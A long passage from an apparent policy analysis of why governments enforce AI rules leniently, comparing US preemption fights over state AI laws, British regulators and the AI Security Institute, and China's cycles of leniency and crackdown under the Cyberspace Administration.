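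In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to do this.

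The Justice Department's newer task force has a wider job than its predecessor, whose work it absorbed in autumn 2026, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It coordinates cases involving AI, and on request the department's lawyers must notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges. It also advises on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". The task force therefore promotes the AI industry and can learn early about cases against that industry, though coordination may simply prevent duplicated work.

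The administration has opposed state AI laws most successfully outside public votes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In February 2026, by contrast, the White House sent a letter calling a Utah bill "unfixable". The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting senator in his party's primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, so supporting the bill evidently did not turn Republican voters against him.

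Colorado also retreated, replacing its broad 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The new version relies mainly on notices, and EPIC says it drops many safety and testing requirements. Federal pressure was one cause, but Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025, and its governor had expressed doubts when he signed it.

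Other states still passed AI laws. New York's governor signed a frontier AI law about a week after Trump's executive order. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026, although the technology trade group CCIA had asked for a veto. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA counted 131 state AI laws in 2025, out of 1,134 bills.

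The administration and the industry have a serious argument for one national standard. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers, president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), warns that conflicting state rules would burden small companies most and that some services might leave a state. CCIA also estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Almost all of that, about $561 billion, comes from the group's own forecast of extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

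Whether anything replaces the state laws matters more for safety. In June 2026, a House draft proposed overriding them for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Fiefia objected that three years is a lifetime in AI.

### What the state laws can do

The state laws vary in scope. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois has assigned existing agencies to enforce AI laws, including a ban on AI therapy and a rule against discriminatory AI in hiring.

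| Law | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Outside audit required | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | No | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No | January 2027 |
| Illinois's ban on AI therapy | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | $10,000 per violation | No | August 2025 |

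The voluntary accord goes further on outside audits than the binding laws in California and New York, which do not require them. An auditor who answered to a state attorney general would have more reason to be frank than one the developer can replace.

The fines are small relative to the developers' revenue. Both laws reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of revenue. A company that saved $50 million by breaking its own safety framework would gain even if California caught it every time, unless the attorney general could count at least 50 separate violations. By comparison, the European Commission can fine a developer with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. The state laws therefore depend mostly on publicity. Developers have to publish what they will do, so that journalists, employees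 and courts can hold them to it.

The two states also fund enforcement differently. California added the work to its attorney general's office and its emergency services office, where it competes for money with their other work. New York put its new office in a department that pays for most of its work by charging the industries it regulates. If the new office is funded the same way, it will have one of the protections that the AI Office in Brussels lacks.

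There is little enforcement to judge so far. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the California law by releasing a coding model without safeguards it had promised in its framework. OpenAI disputed this. The main duties under New York's law had not yet begun by December 2026.

States have acted faster under older laws. In October 2026 eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law over the safety and mental health of young users. Such a case has identifiable victims, so it is much easier to bring than one about a missing risk assessment.

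### The British duty to consider growth

Many British regulators have a growth duty under the Deregulation Act 2015, which requires them to consider the desirability of economic growth and to act only when necessary and proportionate. In 2024 the government extended the duty to the energy, water and communications regulators. Ofcom, the communications regulator, also enforces the online safety law.

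This duty is a mild form of dual mandate. It requires regulators to do no more than consider growth, and official guidance says that it does not excuse firms that break the law. The duty should rarely change the result of a clear case, but it could have more effect on which cases officials choose to open.

In January 2025, British ministers replaced Marcus Bokkerink as chair of the Competition and Markets Authority. The interim chair, Doug Gurr, used to run Amazon's British business. Rachel Reeves, the finance minister, wanted a chair who shared the government's priority of growth. Bokkerink's removal gave his successors a reason to be careful about enforcement that ministers might see as a threat to growth.

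However, the authority's decisions did not clearly change when Gurr replaced Bokkerink. In 2024, under Bokkerink, it examined Amazon's and Google's investments in and partnerships with the AI developer Anthropic, and let them go ahead. In October 2025, under Gurr, it gave Google and Apple a special legal status that allows the authority to impose conduct rules on them. Large investigations take years, so the 2025 decisions may reflect work that began under Bokkerink. The new cases the authority chooses to open under Gurr would be better evidence of whether its approach has changed.

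### The AI Security Institute and the missing bill

Britain tests frontier models through its AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The same department runs the plan to attract data centres and spread the use of AI, and it has signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute is not a separate legal entity and has no power to demand access to a model or stop its release. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and dropped bias and free speech from its focus, leaving dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

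The arrangement has advantages. Companies might share less with an institute that could fine them, and officials who test a model closely learn things that a distant regulator would miss. But a company can stop cooperating, as it can with CAISI, and the department that wants the company's investment has little reason to complain in public.

Labour promised in 2024 to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The government repeated the aim that July in the King's Speech, which sets out its planned laws. More than two years later it had not introduced a bill. Ministers argued that existing regulators understand how AI works in their own fields. Ministers also wanted a wider bill that dealt with copyright. Journalists reported in early 2025 that the government was also delaying to avoid a clash with the Trump administration.

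The risk of losing investment explains the delay in introducing the bill better than a lack of expertise does. Britain had one of the first and best-funded government teams for testing frontier models, so it was better placed than most countries to write rules and check compliance. But it is a medium-sized market that depends on American companies for most frontier models, though it hosts important AI research. Chesterman thought leniency was rational for smaller jurisdictions in that position.

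British regulators can act quickly when a law already applies and the harm is visible. In January 2026, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X within days of reports that Grok was generating fake sexual images. The Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue. No British regulator has comparable power over the risks that the AI Security Institute studies.

### Which explanations fit

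Both governments say they are regulating AI lightly to help it grow, so industrial policy explains much of the record. American officials want to stay ahead of China and avoid different rules in each of the 50 states, while British ministers want investment. These choices about legislation may be right, but the case for waiting is weaker than it was in 2024 because companies have since disclosed the kind of incidents that better rules might have prevented. A government that was waiting for evidence should at least require companies to report such incidents.

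Capture by a united industry is a weaker explanation. Anthropic endorsed California's law, and both Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support for New York's while asking for a national one. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Yet OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund a political group that campaigned against the New York law's sponsor. A company may support regulation because it prefers one national rule to many state ones, or because it expects to meet a rule more cheaply than its rivals. A developer can also ask for a law while lobbying to weaken it, which most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared.

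The public is also less passive than the theory of unorganised beneficiaries assumes. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll from the November 2026 elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress from January 2027, and incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies, Nvidia and the administration's decisions on chip exports.

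Lewis found that Congress most often insulates agencies when the majority distrusts the president, as the new Democratic majority will. After *Slaughter*, Congress cannot protect an AI regulator's head from dismissal, so the theory of agency design predicts that Democrats will look for substitutes. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, is already drafting one by rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill covering developers of the largest models. The original bill would have barred new state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors. State attorneys general, whom the president cannot dismiss, could then continue to enforce their states' stricter rules. Trump could still veto the bill, and Trahan's Republican co-author had not agreed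 to the changes by December.

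## Enforcement of AI rules in China

Several explanations of lenient enforcement assume that governments face elections. In China, the Communist Party does not expect to lose power, firms have no rival party to fund, and courts seldom stop a regulator. If Chinese officials still enforce rules leniently in an industry the government promotes, elections cannot be the reason.

China is a useful test because it has had binding AI rules for longer than most countries and adopted a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030.

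### A cycle of leniency and crackdown

Law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues that Chinese technology regulation moves in cycles. She described the latest cycle to The Wire China in 2024. During the 2010s, regulators did little about large internet companies such as Alibaba, even when competitors complained. In late 2020 they cracked down hard on the same companies. By 2023 the economy was weak and investors were frightened, so regulators eased off again.

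China tightened its regulation of technology companies within days in November 2020. According to Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, four financial regulators published draft rules on 2 November that would make online lenders fund at least 30 percent of the loans they issued jointly with banks. The next day the authorities halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. About a week later the competition authority published draft guidelines for online platforms, and the regulators of banking, data security and education soon took action too.

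Zhang traces both extremes to the way officials earn promotion. They answer to their superiors rather than to the public, so they try to guess what the leadership wants. Suppose the strictness that leaders want lies somewhere between 0 and 100, and an official thinks every level equally likely. Each point by which he is too strict costs his career *a*, and each point by which he is too lax costs *b*. His best choice is the level at which the chance of being too strict equals

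*b* / (*a* + *b*).

While leaders praise the industry, *a* might be 4 and *b* 1, so he chooses 20. After they signal that they have lost patience, *a* might be 1 and *b* 4, so he chooses 80. Enforcement becomes four times as strict, even though the firms behave as before and his average guess about what leaders want is still 50.

Competition between agencies makes the swing from lax to strict enforcement larger. A crackdown gives each agency a chance to extend its powers, and one that holds back may lose influence to the others. Firms rarely resist, so little stops an agency from going too far.

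News of harm also reaches China's leaders late. Officials who depend on their superiors for promotion have little reason to report that a favoured industry is causing trouble. Zhang describes a chronic lack of information in the regulatory hierarchy, and sees the same pattern of delay followed by forceful action in China's handling of Covid-19 and its 2021 energy shortage. If a harm doubles every six months and leaders learn of it after 18 months, it will have grown eightfold by then.

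Zhang does not think the crackdown was arbitrary. She told The Wire China that the central bank had been tightening its rules for financial technology companies since 2018, after scandals at two private financial groups. The bank feared that companies like Ant would lend other people's money while risking little of their own. The cycle therefore explains the crackdown's timing and excess better than the concern behind it. The cycle is also easier to recognise afterwards than to predict, since almost any level of enforcement fits one of its stages.

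### The ministries that promote AI and the one that polices it

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, offers an account of when leaders change their signals. It divides Chinese AI policy into four periods.

| Period | Priority | Leading agency | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Growth | Ministry of Science and Technology | Leaders thought China was behind in technology |
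| 2020 to late 2022 | Control | Cyberspace Administration of China | The economy grew 8.4 percent in 2021, and Chinese firms led in facial recognition |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Growth | Cyberspace Administration, with the National Development and Reform Commission | ChatGPT appeared, the United States restricted chip exports, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent |
| From early 2025 | Unsettled | Unsettled | The Chinese developer DeepSeek caught up with American rivals, but the economy stayed weak |

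Three ministries work mainly to promote AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology carries out much of the 2017 plan, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology helps companies use AI, and the National Development and Reform Commission coordinates industrial strategy. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) does most of the enforcement. Its predecessor belonged to the party's propaganda department, and it draws its authority from a commission that President Xi Jinping chairs. Its main concern has always been what people can read and say online.

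Singer and Sheehan argue that China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind. This is the reverse of the usual worry that an industry becomes harder to regulate as it grows. The government fined Alibaba $2.8 billion when it was one of the country's most powerful companies. An industry's size gives it less protection from a government that does not need its workers' votes. The pattern is based on three completed periods, so it is a plausible interpretation rather than a tested rule.

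### The 2023 rules on generative AI

In the third period, China issued its main rules for generative AI. The CAC drafted them alone in April 2023. Scholars published objections, and companies including Baidu quietly lobbied for changes. Seven agencies, among them the three that promote AI, issued a much milder version in July.

| Issue | April draft | July rules |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Providers must ensure that output is true and accurate | Providers must take appropriate measures |
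| Illegal output | Providers must adjust the model within three months | No deadline |
| Users who break the rules | Providers must suspend or end the service | Providers may give a warning or limit some functions |

The July rules also apply only to services for the public. They do not cover companies that use AI internally or laboratories that have not released a model.

Writing in early 2024, Zhang argued that these rules mattered more as a signal of government policy than for what they prohibited. The ministries had disagreed in public about AI, so a text that all of them signed was credible evidence that the supporters of growth had won. This reassured investors and showed officials and judges what leaders expected. The rules also encouraged companies, universities and public bodies to work together and share computing power and data. She thought they gave the public little protection.

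The early record supported her view. The CAC approved 11 companies' services about two weeks after the rules took effect in August 2023. Lawyers told her that by the end of the year many companies only had to register their safety assessments with a local CAC office instead of waiting for a licence. In November the Beijing Internet Court recognised a man's copyright in a picture he had made with an AI image generator, and the judge later said that such protection would encourage people to use AI.

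However, the rules had been in force for only about half a year when Zhang wrote, so a lack of cases against AI companies was weak evidence of leniency. The same is true of the European Commission's first months of enforcement.

Later research supports part of her reading. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, find that local governments rely on subsidies and selective oversight more than on rigid enforcement. Cities compete to become centres of AI, and a city that has paid to attract a company has little reason to punish it. But the state usually owns only a minority of a company's shares, and companies help shape the rules they have to follow, so Cheng and Lim reject the common picture of a state that simply commands its AI companies.

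### Registration, labels and the campaign of 2026

The government planned a comprehensive AI law in 2023 but delayed it during the push for growth. China still had no law specifically on AI in December 2025 (Ding, *China's regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2025), and in September 2026 Xinhua still described the framework for generative AI as a set of separate regulations (*China cracks down on AI misuse*, 2026). Without a broad law, which might have given other agencies clear duties over discrimination or dangerous models, the CAC remains in charge of most AI enforcement.

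Providers have to register a model before launch if it could influence public opinion. According to Ding, provincial and central offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China review the documents and test the model, which goes beyond the local registration that Zhang's lawyers described. Singer and Sheehan report that the number of registered services rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024. The increase could reflect faster reviews, easier reviews or more applicants.

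Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video have also had to carry a visible label or one embedded in the file. Rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, followed in July 2026.

On 30 April 2026, the CAC began its largest enforcement effort, a four-month campaign covering harmful content, model registration and the security of training data (People's Daily Online, *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production*, 2026). The figures for the first phase come from Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign*, and those for the second from Xinhua.

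| | First phase | Second phase, to 2 September |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Unregistered models, weak safety reviews, tampering with training data, missing labels | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors |
| AI products removed, or websites and apps penalised | More than 14,000 | More than 2,400 |
| Items of content removed | More than 6 million | More than 5.61 million |
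| Accounts penalised | More than 26,000 | More than 49,000 |

These numbers show that the CAC can act on a very large scale, but not how many breaches it missed or how serious the removed material was. Both sets of numbers come from the regulator through state media. The CAC has said it will keep monitoring new risks, but a campaign with an end date gives companies a reason to wait until it is over.

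Zhang predicted in 2024 that the authorities would prosecute individuals who made deepfakes while protecting large AI companies. Much of the second phase fits that prediction. The examples in VietTimes' *Trung Quốc mạnh tay dọn rác mạng* are mostly social media accounts that faked disaster scenes, copied celebrities' faces or made violent cartoons for children, along with some chatbot apps. Xinhua describes ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu as having improved their own checks.

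*China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports one possible exception: the CAC punished two ByteDance apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for breaking the labelling rules. If this report from a small news site is right, large companies can be punished, at least when the breach makes it harder for the authorities to control information.

### Strictness by type of harm

Chinese enforcement is strictest where AI could weaken the party's control of public debate. CAC teams audit models to check that they respond acceptably to politically sensitive questions. Even here, officials have relaxed slightly. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials worry less about a chatbot's mistake than about a viral post because only one user sees the mistake.

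The CAC has been strict on privacy when a company defied the government. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York against regulators' advice, and the CAC opened a cybersecurity review and ordered app stores to remove its app. But Zhang told The Wire China in 2024 that no company had yet faced an investigation for violating data rules under the generative AI measures. The law required companies to protect personal information in both cases, so the difference probably lies in what leaders wanted.

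Copyright enforcement depends more on private lawsuits, which have had mixed results. The Beijing ruling helped people who use AI tools. But Ding describes a judgment in which the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI provider liable for infringing output because the provider had not taken reasonable care. This is evidence that Chinese courts do not always protect the industry.

Enforcement has been least visible on the safety of the most capable models. Zhang cites a 2023 review which found that some leading Chinese models had not been rigorously tested for dangerous capabilities. Sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments around the start of 2025, and Xi has since warned of unprecedented risks. Mills reports that a new edition of the CAC's AI safety framework, published in September 2026, covers open-source models and AI agents. But none of the penalties that Xinhua and VietTimes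 describe concerned a model that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon.

This pattern resembles the river pollution case, where Chinese officials controlled the factories whose waste their superiors could measure. Political answers are also easy to measure, because a reviewer can ask a chatbot a thousand political questions and count the bad answers. There is no equally simple test for whether a model might help a terrorist, and that risk does not embarrass officials' superiors unless a disaster happens.

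### Whether China is stricter than Western countries

Some people argue that China enforces AI rules more heavily than any Western country. When Zhang wrote in 2024, China was the only country that required companies to get a licence before launching certain generative AI services. In 2023 the authorities told Tencent and Ant not to offer access to ChatGPT, and Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store on government orders. In the 2026 campaign, the Cyberspace Administration of China removed thousands of products within months, while the European Commission had not yet fined any model developer.

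Emmie Hine, a researcher in AI governance, disputed this view in an article for CEPA, a policy research institute, written before the EU's AI Act took effect. She described China's rules as reactive and its enforcement as spotty. In her view, the government keeps many rules that it can suddenly enforce when a company threatens stability, as it did in 2020 with a competition law from 2008.

The disagreement is partly about which harms to count. Suppose failing the review would delay a model by three months and cost its developer 50 million. If reviewers are certain to notice politically unacceptable answers, the developer has reason to spend up to 50 million to prevent them. If reviewers never test whether the model could help someone make a weapon, the review gives the developer no reason to spend anything on preventing that. China is stricter than Western countries about what a model may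 say, and it reviews models before release, when compliance is cheapest. There is much less evidence that its enforcement is stricter for other dangers.

A government can also control a company for reasons that have little to do with protecting the public. Officials in Zhejiang province reportedly screen DeepSeek's potential investors, and some of its employees have reportedly surrendered their passports. These measures protect commercial and state secrets but would not stop DeepSeek from releasing an unsafe model.

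A lack of rules does not always help an industry. Ding explains that China's road safety law assumes a licensed human driver, so companies can get only local trial permits for fully driverless vehicles. A government that put promoting AI above everything else would probably have removed this obstacle by now.

### Which explanations need elections

China's record strongly supports industrial policy as an explanation for under-enforcement. The government invests in AI companies, buys their products and writes the rules for them. It softened those rules when it thought China was falling behind, even though no opposition party could have punished it for losing jobs. Growth still matters to the Communist Party because it helps justify the party's rule. Lindblom's argument that governments fear a fall in investment therefore applies in China too, although that fear did not prevent the 2020 crackdown.

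Regulatory competition also occurs without elections. Provinces and cities compete for AI companies with subsidies, and the central government sees itself in a race with the United States. Local officials want growth to advance their careers rather than to win votes, but the effect on enforcement can be the same.

Organised firms have influence in China, though they obtain it differently than in a democracy. Pony Ma, the founder of Tencent, submitted more than 50 proposals to the national legislature, and other companies have relatives of senior officials as investors. In 2017 a draft law on online commerce contained eight detailed provisions on data protection, most of which disappeared after companies lobbied. But this influence lasts only as long as leaders tolerate it. The public has even fewer ways to organise than in a democracy, although outrage can still prompt regulators to act.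 Hine traces China's rules on recommendation algorithms partly to an exposé of how an app pushed delivery workers to take risks in traffic.

The dual-mandate explanation does not fully explain China's case, because China gives promotion and policing largely to different agencies, yet the promoters still weakened the CAC's draft. As with American offshore drilling, separating the agencies moved the conflict up to the leaders who control both. The CAC is not insulated from politics either, but it is strict because its political superiors care about its main task. This suggests that insulation matters most for harms that leaders would rather ignore.

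A shortage of people who can test advanced models is a more plausible explanation for weak enforcement than a general lack of capacity, because China can remove 14,000 AI products in a few months. Late reporting makes the problem worse, and it also weakens the argument that China's leniency is sound policy. Waiting for evidence of harm is reasonable only if officials will pass that evidence on, and they have little reason to do so while leaders are still calling for growth.

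Other explanations do depend on elections. The mayors Holland studied tolerated street vendors to win poor people's votes, and American regulators seemed to spare large employers more in presidential election years. Moe's account of agency design depends on parties expecting to lose office. None of these mechanisms has a close equivalent in China, where officials watch for changes in the leadership's mood instead.

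Such a change may be under way. ABC Color's *China pide crear "barrera de seguridad" para la IA ante avances locales* (2026) reports that an official named Chen called for stronger supervision of AI data, algorithms and computing infrastructure in an article that the CAC published in September 2026. He also called for healthy and orderly development, so ambitious officials could read the article as a call for either tighter control or growth. Chinese models have moved closer to the best American ones, and by Singer and Sheehan's reasoning this makes tighter control more likely.

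Companies in China, like firms elsewhere, may doubt a government's promise to enforce rules strictly later. But they also cannot rely on a promise of leniency, because no court or election would stop leaders from breaking it. A developer might therefore spend heavily on pleasing officials and little on preventing accidents, since the next crackdown may have nothing to do with safety.
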